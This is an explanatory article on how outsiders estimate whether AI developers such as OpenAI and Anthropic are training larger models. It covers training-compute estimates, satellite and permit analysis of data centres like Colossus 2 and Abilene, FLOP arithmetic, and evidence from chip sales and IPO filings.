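# Who is already training the next generation of AI models, and how outsiders can tell

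## What counts as training at the next scale, and why is it not public?

Large AI models take months to train, and the companies that train them usually say little about a model before they release it. Outsiders who want to know earlier whether a larger model is coming have to rely on public evidence: data centre construction, contracts for chips and electricity, company accounts, job advertisements, leaks, remarks by executives, and the few disclosures that the law requires. Most of this evidence concerns how much computing capacity a company has, with very little about what the company is using it for, and it is easy to mistake evidence of capacity for evidence of use. The main cases here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

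### How a large model is made

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights through a huge number of additions and multiplications, each called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The usual measure of training scale is the total FLOP used to train the model, written in powers of ten. For example, 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. People in the field call computing power in general "compute".

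In pretraining, the first phase, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, and the training process adjusts its weights slightly after each batch of predictions. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. The developer then trains it further in a phase called post-training. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the part of post-training that has grown fastest. In RL, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, and the training process adjusts it according to how well it did. The developer can put the same base model through RL again six months later, with more or better tasks, and release the result as another product.

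Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, competes with training for chips. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development.

A cluster is a group of AI chips with connections fast enough for all of them to work on one training run. A run used to be limited by the size of a single cluster. No single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, so the company had to spread the run over several. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* records OpenAI's chief system architect explaining this.

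### Three things with one name

"Next-generation model" can mean a new and larger base model, a much larger RL run on an existing base model, or whatever the company sells under the next version number.

Suppose a developer has released a model called Alder 4, which took 100 units of compute in pretraining and 10 in RL. The company now spends 50 units on a new RL run on the same base model. An employee who tells a friend "we're training at a completely new scale" is right about RL, but a journalist who hears this and reports that a bigger base model is in training is wrong, because the base model hasn't changed. If the company had instead spent 12 units on RL and called the result Alder 5, the version number would have changed even though the amount of training barely had.

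Real version numbers are also a poor guide. Each whole-number generation of GPT used to take about 100 times more training compute than the one before, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to better returns from RL. Until about September 2024, most developers used some 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. New methods then made tripling the much smaller post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, so OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 was likely an attempt at "GPT-5". If so, OpenAI settled on the name after the training run.

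A series of versions may also share one base model. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 uses the same pretraining as Opus 4.0, but this is unconfirmed. Work on existing products can continue while a new base model is delayed. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. The delay did not affect the current Claude models, as Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, so a new Claude version in December would not contradict the announcement.

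A next-scale run is a pretraining or RL run that uses at least about three times as much compute as the same phase of any model the developer has released. The threshold is a judgement call, but a lower one would include too many runs. Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

Training spending has to be compared phase by phase, because a large increase in one phase may barely change the total. Epoch AI illustrates GPT-4.5 with round numbers of about $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Spending ten times as much on post-training would be a very large step in RL but would raise the total by only 9%.

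The definition also has to be relative to the developer's own past models, because fixed thresholds become outdated. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. But a relative definition requires knowing how much compute went into the models already on sale, which developers rarely publish.

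### The ladder of known scales

What exists instead is a set of outside estimates, most of them from Epoch AI. The main rungs are these (xAI, which makes Grok, is Elon Musk's AI company):

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute | Epoch AI's rating of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | low precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | low precision |
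| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | speculative |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | high precision |
| Grok 4 | xAI | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | none stated |

Where a developer has disclosed enough, Epoch AI calculates a model's training compute from the size of the model and its data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Otherwise it often estimates compute from test scores. When it tried that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. A threshold of three is well within that range, so test scores alone cannot establish that a model was a step up in scale.

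Even Epoch AI's figures are not always consistent. Its breakdown of OpenAI's spending has GPT-4.5 training on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip commonly used as a standard for comparison) for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 30% of their theoretical speed, even the low ends of both ranges would give about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the figure in the table.

Developers occasionally disclose partial information about a model's scale. In early 2025, Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, reproduced the statement. From hints like this, Epoch AI could only narrow the model's training compute to between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly a tenfold range.

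Grok 4 had the largest published estimate of training compute in September 2025, and a year later Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. No comparable estimate has turned up for any closed model of 2026 (one whose developer does not release its weights). In early December 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* included tests of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra but no figure for the compute used to train either. Private guesses about the size of such models are unconfirmed.

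Extrapolation does not fill the gap very well. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, starting from Grok 4, released in July 2025, the largest run of December 2026 should be near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But in 2025 Epoch analyst Josh You expected no new pretraining run of even 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. RL might account for some of the difference, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

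### From capacity to release

Developers start work on a large model by renting or building data centre capacity, well before training begins. Outsiders see this step best, because data centres need land, permits and power. Epoch AI tracks these sites with satellite images and permit records. By its median estimates, OpenAI had the use of computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic about 1.2 million.

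Experiments come next, and they take far more of the money than most people expect. Researchers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, and do "derisking runs" to find potential problems before the big run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final training runs with all spending on research compute. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, whose stock-market filings made the calculation possible. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably accounted for a higher share of the computation itself. Still, a company can spend enormous amounts on research without having started a next-scale run, and that spending is often all outsiders can see of this stage.

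Then pretraining begins, normally with no public trace unless someone at the company mentions it. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, according to leaked data that Transformer cites. GPT-4.5's run probably lasted from May to September 2024. The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at around nine months, because beyond that a developer could start later with better chips and methods and still finish ahead. So it is reasonable to expect a large run to take three to nine months.

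RL comes next, possibly in several rounds. A developer can also run RL on the old base model while the new one is still in pretraining. How long this phase typically takes is not public. The developer then tests the model's safety and capabilities, and its own staff often use the model for a while. By then more people know about the model, including some outside evaluators, so leaks become more likely. At release, the developer announces a name and a price and usually publishes some documentation of the tests, but seldom a compute figure.

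Epoch AI notes that developers often announce a model weeks or months after training ends. If GPT-4.5 did finish training in September 2024, its release came about five months later, and about nine months after the run began. A new release is therefore evidence of what its developer was training half a year or more earlier. The developer may or may not have started its next run by release day.

### Why developers keep quiet

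Companies rarely explain their silence, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from their circumstances and from what they say on other occasions. The obvious reason is competition. If most of the money spent on a model goes to finding out what works, a rival who learns the answer can get similar results for a fraction of the amount. Denain and Wu add that merely learning that something is possible helps a rival to focus. The leads at stake are short. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Amodei says that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

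Security is another reason for secrecy, since anyone who steals a model's weights has the model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect what it calls algorithmic secrets. A company taking these precautions has little reason to announce which cluster is training which model.

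Investors are another reason for companies to keep training runs private. Announcing a huge run leads people to expect a huge result by some date, and the run may disappoint. Many people expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023, but OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a cool reception. Anthropic has had public shareholders since 19 November 2026, so investors can now trade on what it says about its training schedule. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, WPXI reported, though it is unclear whether the delay contributed, since a later product is not an obvious reason to buy.

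### Why outsiders want to know

Some people want advance notice of much larger models so that they have time to prepare. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the industry needs to slow down enough to get through the current period safely. In another 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks, which could harm banks and critical infrastructure, and that biological risks may follow soon. Several months' notice of a much larger model would help the people who have to patch these systems far more than a press release on the day it comes out.

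Others want to check whether companies keep their promises. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns companies had announced were a good first step, but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". A pledge to delay a training run is hard to verify if outsiders cannot tell whether the run has begun. Without compute figures, forecasters also cannot easily tell how much progress came from bigger runs and how much came from better methods, and the two kinds of progress may not continue at the same rate.

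Regulators have the most practical need for this information. According to Mathur, Amodei's proposed legislation would require companies to assess risks before they begin training a new frontier model, and would let regulators block training as well as release. Such rules depend on someone knowing that a run is about to start and what kind of run it is. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI have largely assumed that more pretraining is the route to more capable models, while developers were already turning to other methods. A regulator who watches only for larger base models could miss a very large RL run on an old one.

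## What can be worked out from a data centre?

A data centre that can train a frontier model is hard to hide, because it covers the area of many football fields and can draw as much electricity as a large city uses. Outsiders can use satellite images and public documents to estimate how much power its computers can draw. From the power they can estimate roughly how many chips the site has, and from the chips, how many FLOP it could put into one training run. The early steps work surprisingly well, but the last one depends on how long a run lasts and how much of the site it uses, which satellite images can't show.

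### Finding a site and measuring its cooling

Epoch AI keeps the main public database of these sites. By late 2026 it covered 96 data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts (GW). IT power is the electricity the computers can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are within about 10 kilometres of each other.

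Researchers first have to find the site. Epoch AI relies on news reports, company announcements and social media, and sometimes on luck. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, its staff came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. After a newspaper mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched free, low-resolution satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, zoomed in, and matched the buildings they found against an Amazon site in Indiana.

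A large data centre looks a lot like a warehouse from above. The differences are in the equipment around it: rows of backup generators, an electrical substation, and cooling units with fans on top. The cooling is the most useful of these because it can be turned into a number. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses ends up as heat, and something has to carry that heat away. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity varies with the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. The estimate is then

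IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies and lighting also give off. To get the whole facility's power, including cooling, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). They got almost exactly the same capacity from the cooling-water flow listed in a permit for the building.

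Permits are the other main source. Backup generators burn diesel, so a data centre normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Owners often install enough generators to power the whole site, although this is becoming less common at the biggest sites. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Company statements provide some of the missing details. For the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six separate sources on total power, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

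The cooling estimate could in theory be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because the same unit can remove very different amounts of heat depending on how hard the operator runs it, and an image does not show how fast a fan is turning. In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as a known number of chips, its model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. This overstates the model's accuracy a little, since Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. A further analysis suggests that 80% of the model's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

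Misidentifying cooling equipment can distort an estimate more than misjudging its speed. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard design because no fans are obvious from above, yet one such building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors.

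### What the images add to company announcements

Outsiders have reason to check on data centres even when companies announce them, because the announcements can be unreliable. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that also analyses images of nuclear sites, follows a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced it in October 2024 and promised to have it running by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the same April announcement gave December 2026 for the end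 of the first phase, more than a year after the data centre was supposed to be running.

The study's other case is Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI. In 2024 the company sought to run 15 temporary gas turbines there. By April 2025, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35, and xAI began removing the extra ones after the public complained. The photographs also showed a third substation about the same size as a 150 MW one nearby, and the local utility later confirmed that its capacity was roughly the same. Outsiders can therefore use pictures of equipment to find gaps between what a company says or has permission for and what it has built.

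Satellite images are much less helpful once building work ends. A finished data centre hardly changes from month to month, and cars in the car park show only that staff are there. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite imagery is good for checking construction but poor for measuring computing or activity inside. Images of the foundations may reveal how many rows of computer racks a building will hold, but an image of the roof won't show whether anyone has installed them. Thermal images might do better, because a data centre gives off heat only when it is working. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched a thermal satellite that can pick out details about 3.5 metres across. But even a clear heat signature wouldn't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

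The study is not a fully independent check on Epoch AI's method, because its author had worked on the Epoch AI database and did not redo the power calculations.

### From megawatts to chips

Once the IT power is known, the number of chips follows from how much each one draws:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the server, the network and other computing equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that one building at the site has an IT power of 103 MW and holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. That is about 2.06 kilowatts (kW) per chip, of which the chip itself uses about 1.2 kW. Eight such buildings would have an IT power of 824 MW and hold about 400,000 chips.

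The type of chip is the weak point in these estimates because it can't be seen from outside. Unless the company has disclosed it, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. A wrong guess matters because chips differ a lot in how much computing they do per watt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, as having the most power of any tracked data centre in November 2026, at 1,037 MW. But Colossus 2, the newer SpaceXAI site in Memphis, had about a third more computing power on 946 MW.

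Epoch AI compares such sites by converting their computing power into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. It divides the total speed of a site's chips by the speed of one H100, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A GB200 is about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and the whole Abilene site is about 1.02 million.

Two mistakes in this step can each double the answer. The first is to take speeds directly from Nvidia's data sheets, which usually quote them "with sparsity", a shortcut for calculations that contain many zeros. Most training cannot use it, so the real speed is half the advertised one. The second is to miscount the processors. Strictly, a GB200 is a module containing two processors, called B200s, but Epoch AI has found that people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200 chips usually mean 50,000 B200s. This section follows the industry's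 usage.

### The gigawatt that was not there yet

The most public test of these methods came in January 2026. On 17 January Musk wrote on X that Colossus 2 was operational, that it was the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", and that it would be upgraded to 1.5 GW in April. Two days later Epoch AI replied that the site did not have enough cooling to run 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB200) at full power, even in winter, when cold air makes cooling easier. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, reproduces both posts and puts the site's cooling capacity at 350 MW.

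Even 350 MW was probably more than the site was using. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* now puts its IT power that month at 239 MW, with new cooling equipment being installed before the chips. The lower estimate comes partly from a document that Musk's company SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI, had to file with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s using about 210 MW. Adding the usual 14% for other computing equipment gives 239 MW.

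Outsiders had reached the same answer months earlier by counting cooling equipment. *xAI's Colossus 2*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, counted 119 chillers at the site in August 2025 and estimated that they could cool about 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 GB200s. Epoch AI counted 121 in September. The method deserves some trust because its results agree with the numbers the company later gave for its own equipment under legal liability.

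Colossus 2 did grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it had 490 MW of IT power in April 2026 and 946 MW by mid-June, which was still its latest estimate in December. That is just under a gigawatt for the IT equipment, but about 1.3 GW for the whole facility, using Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4 for cooling and other overhead. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, similarly estimated in mid-May that 59 gas turbines visible in satellite images could generate about 1.3 GW for the site. So the facility reached a gigawatt roughly four or five months after Musk announced it. Epoch AI expects 1.5 GW of IT power in February 2027.

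Outsiders can measure what stands on a site better than they can predict when the rest will be ready. Epoch AI's own forecasts have also been too early. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would pass a gigawatt of total facility power in February 2026 and that Abilene would do so in July. Abilene still had only six of its eight buildings in September, about 880 MW in total.

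These estimates make it possible to track the world's largest data centre over time. The table shows each site that took or extended the record for computing power.

| Date of estimate | Site | H100-equivalents | Owner of the chips | Users in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic |
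| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 | Meta | Meta |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | Meta | Meta |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,110,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |

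According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled about every seven months, or grown about 3.3 times a year. This rate is uncertain because it is based on so few data points. When Epoch varied its estimates within their likely errors, growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. For these record-setting sites, Epoch expects the true computing power to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate 80% of the time, and the opening date within three months. It does not expect any site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

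### From chips to a training run

The number of FLOP in a training run is a simple product:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the fastest a chip could run in theory. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. GPT-4 is a realistic example. Its 25,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would have produced 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days at full speed. The estimated total of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies a utilisation of about 33%.

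For a newer run, take 100,000 GB200 chips, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Assume 40% utilisation and 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

With 400,000 chips and nothing else changed, the result is about 3.5 × 10²⁷. The smaller run would be about 1.7 times the size of Grok 4's and about 13 times the size of GPT-4.5's.

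The peak speed used here is for numbers stored in 16 bits. Chips can handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast, though less precisely, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses them. Lee used 16-bit speeds in the comparison with GPT-4 to match how GPT-4 was trained. Switching to 8 bits does not necessarily double the result, because some parts of the calculation still need more precision and it is harder to keep a faster chip busy. The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

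| Assumptions | 100,000 chips | 400,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 100 days | 8.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 16-bit, 30% utilisation, 100 days | 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 120 days | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 270 days | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 9.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit, 30% utilisation, 100 days | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 5.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit, 40% utilisation, 100 days | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 6.9 × 10²⁷ |

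Most of the uncertainty about a training run's total computation comes from factors unrelated to the building, such as the run's length, which better satellite images would not reveal. The estimate of a large site's computing power is probably within 30% or so, but a run might reasonably last three months or nine, and that alone changes the total threefold.

A run on more chips also has to last long enough to count as a step up in scale. Four times as many chips give four times as many FLOP only if the run lasts as long and is as efficient. If the 100,000-chip run took 100 days, an equally efficient run on 400,000 chips would have to last at least 75 days to use three times as many FLOP, the threshold used here for a next-scale run.

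The power planned for the Abilene site is roughly enough to run 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks of 72, so 400,000 chips need about 5,556 racks. At 140 kW per rack, they would draw about 780 MW, almost all of Abilene's planned IT power of 824 MW. The 140 kW figure is reasonable because SpaceX's filing implies about 137 kW per rack and Epoch AI's numbers for Abilene imply about 130 kW. Adding 14% for other computing equipment raises the total to about 890 MW, slightly more than planned, but the difference is well within the error of the estimates.

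News reports often give Abilene's size as 1.2 GW. That figure includes cooling and other overhead for eight buildings at 147 MW each, or about 1.18 GW in total. The racks themselves draw 780 MW, but the remaining third is not spare power.

### What Jensen Huang said

The numbers in the example come from remarks about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said at the launch that Astra came from its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia makes) at its Stargate site in Texas. Stargate is OpenAI's data centre programme. Its only Texas site with working chips at the time was Abilene, so OpenAI must have meant that one.

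A few days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that Astra had trained on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) took this to mean 100,000 server racks, despite the GPUs in its headline. The power calculation rules out racks, because at 140 kW each they would draw 14 GW, nearly as much as all 96 data centres in Epoch AI's database combined. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was clearer in an interview quoted by PC Gamer, where he called it OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

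The construction record is consistent with what he said. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had two working buildings from late December 2025 until about May 2026, and that two buildings hold about 100,000 chips.

Huang also wrote in his post that 400,000 GPUs would come online next. 박 (2026), a Korean reporter, pointed out in *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다* that Huang had not said when, what the chips were for, or whether they were connected to Astra. It is also unclear whether he meant 400,000 in total or 400,000 on top of the first 100,000. A total of 400,000 would closely match what Abilene's eight buildings can hold, but if he meant 400,000 more, some would have to go elsewhere.

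Other outlets were less careful. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported that Huang had announced a training run for the next model using 400,000 GPUs at once. Huang had talked about hardware becoming available, but did not say that OpenAI would use all of it for one run. OpenAI may well do so, but it could also use the chips to serve customers or run thousands of smaller experiments.

Infobae also reported that Astra's training took 90 to 120 days and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. It named no source for the duration, and neither OpenAI nor Huang seems to have confirmed it. The cost cannot serve as a check, because it is just the duration multiplied by the number of chips and a rental price of $2.50 to $3.50 an hour. (For example, 100,000 chips for 90 days at $2.50 an hour cost $540 million.)

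The construction dates allow a looser estimate that does not depend on press reports. If two buildings were ready on 24 December 2025 and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, a run on 100,000 chips at Abilene had at most 253 days, some of which must have gone to testing. A run of 90 to 120 days fits, but so does one of 60 or 200 days. With the other assumptions unchanged, 60 to 200 days gives between 5 × 10²⁶ and 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI could also have started in one building and added chips as they arrived. The formula would then need the average number of chips, which nobody outside the company knows.

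OpenAI and Huang also didn't say whether the "training run" was pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. Comparing it with GPT-4.5's total therefore gives only a rough idea of how much bigger Astra's base model is.

### One site, several sites and several users

Applied to a whole data centre, the formula gives an upper limit on the compute of any training run confined to that site. For Colossus 2, the largest site, the limit is about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, assuming 16-bit speeds and 40% utilisation. Actual runs will usually be smaller. Epoch AI says that data centres' average power draw is typically 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance, and that the buildings at one site may not share a network. A company can also divide a fully networked site among many jobs.

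A run can also spread over several sites and use more computing power than any one of them could supply. This is difficult for pretraining because, after every batch of data, all the chips have to combine their adjustments to the weights before they can continue. For a model with a trillion weights stored in two bytes each, that could mean sending about 2 terabytes between cities many thousands of times. Inside a building, short and very fast cables carry this traffic, but sending it hundreds of kilometres can leave expensive chips waiting. OpenAI nevertheless trained GPT-4.5 across several sites, and SemiAnalysis describes Google as a master of training across data centres. Epoch AI, however, considers clusters that join several campuses uncommon and knows of demonstrations only below frontier scale.

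Reinforcement learning (RL) is easier to split across sites than pretraining. Separate groups of chips can work through the tasks with little communication between them. They send back the model's attempts and scores, and occasionally receive a new copy of the weights. A very large RL run might use spare chips at half a dozen ordinary sites, none of which would look unusual from above. Outsiders who watch only the biggest campus would have a fair chance of noticing the capacity for a large pretraining run, but almost no chance of noticing an RL run spread out in this way.

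Some of those sites might not be in any public database. Epoch AI estimates that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It has looked hardest for the largest sites, so it is unlikely to have missed a very large one, at least in the United States, but it could have missed many smaller ones.

Plans are a poor guide to a single company's future capacity, because both the plans and the tenants change. At Abilene, a developer celebrated "topping off" the eighth building, but The Information explained that workers had only raised the last structural frame. The full site was due by mid-2026. In September Oracle, which owns the chips, said it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer. Epoch AI estimates that the other two opened around 1 November, based on how long an earlier building took to get from the same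 stage to completion, but Oracle had given no date for them. Oracle's statement therefore covers only about 300,000 of the 400,000 chips.

OpenAI had also planned to expand the campus to 2.1 GW, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI dropped the plan and Microsoft took the neighbouring 900 MW site. Someone who saw both sites from the air in 2027 and remembered the original announcement would credit OpenAI with nearly twice the capacity it has there.

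Ownership can mislead in the same way. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* states that Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all of the site's computing capacity. This is one of several such leases between developers. SpaceXAI now shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a programming tool, and no public source gives how much of the site each company uses. The estimate of Colossus 1's capacity stayed at about 280,000 H100-equivalents when Anthropic took over, because the agreement changed only whose models ran there.

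## What do chip purchases, power contracts and company accounts reveal?

Financial documents can show who is paying for the computers and how much, which satellite images do not. In 2026 they became far more detailed for one developer, Anthropic. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a prospectus, known as a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October and an amended version on 2 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes a 335-page document with figures for compute spending and for contracts with the main suppliers. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so outsiders know less about its accounts.

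### From an order to a working chip

A developer that signs a contract for compute usually waits a long time before it can use it. The supplier has to get the chips made, and somebody has to construct a building with enough cooling and electricity. Technicians then install, connect and test the racks. A delay at one step holds up everything after it, so a finished building can still lack power or chips. Anthropic warned investors about several of these problems, including slow permits for power connections, lawsuits and chip shortages, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

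Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Most of the chips it was using in early December 2026 should therefore come from contracts signed between about June and December 2025. On the same schedule, a contract signed in December 2026 would supply chips between December 2027 and June 2028, long after any run now under way has finished.

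Anthropic's orders for tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs, show that chips can arrive months or years after a company orders them. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) reports an October 2025 agreement for up to a million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt due by 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic ordered another 3.5 gigawatts, but ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* gives 2027 as the earliest start. That is at least eight months after the announcement, so the new order was not a sign of a bigger training run that spring. The prospectus lists further TPU capacity, worth an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, for delivery from 2028 to 2031.

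Chip sales are a more current sign of computing power than contracts are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that a chip starts work between one and a half and six months after Nvidia records the sale, most often after about three months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they have the computing power of about 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. If TPUs take as long to install as Nvidia's chips, most of these should be running by the end of March 2027.

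Sales figures rarely identify who uses the chips. Two million H100-equivalents is more than Anthropic's estimated total at the end of 2025, but outsiders can't tell from the shipments how many chips went to Anthropic and how many to Google itself. Nvidia's sales are an even weaker clue about OpenAI, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Nvidia did say in an annual report that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud providers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

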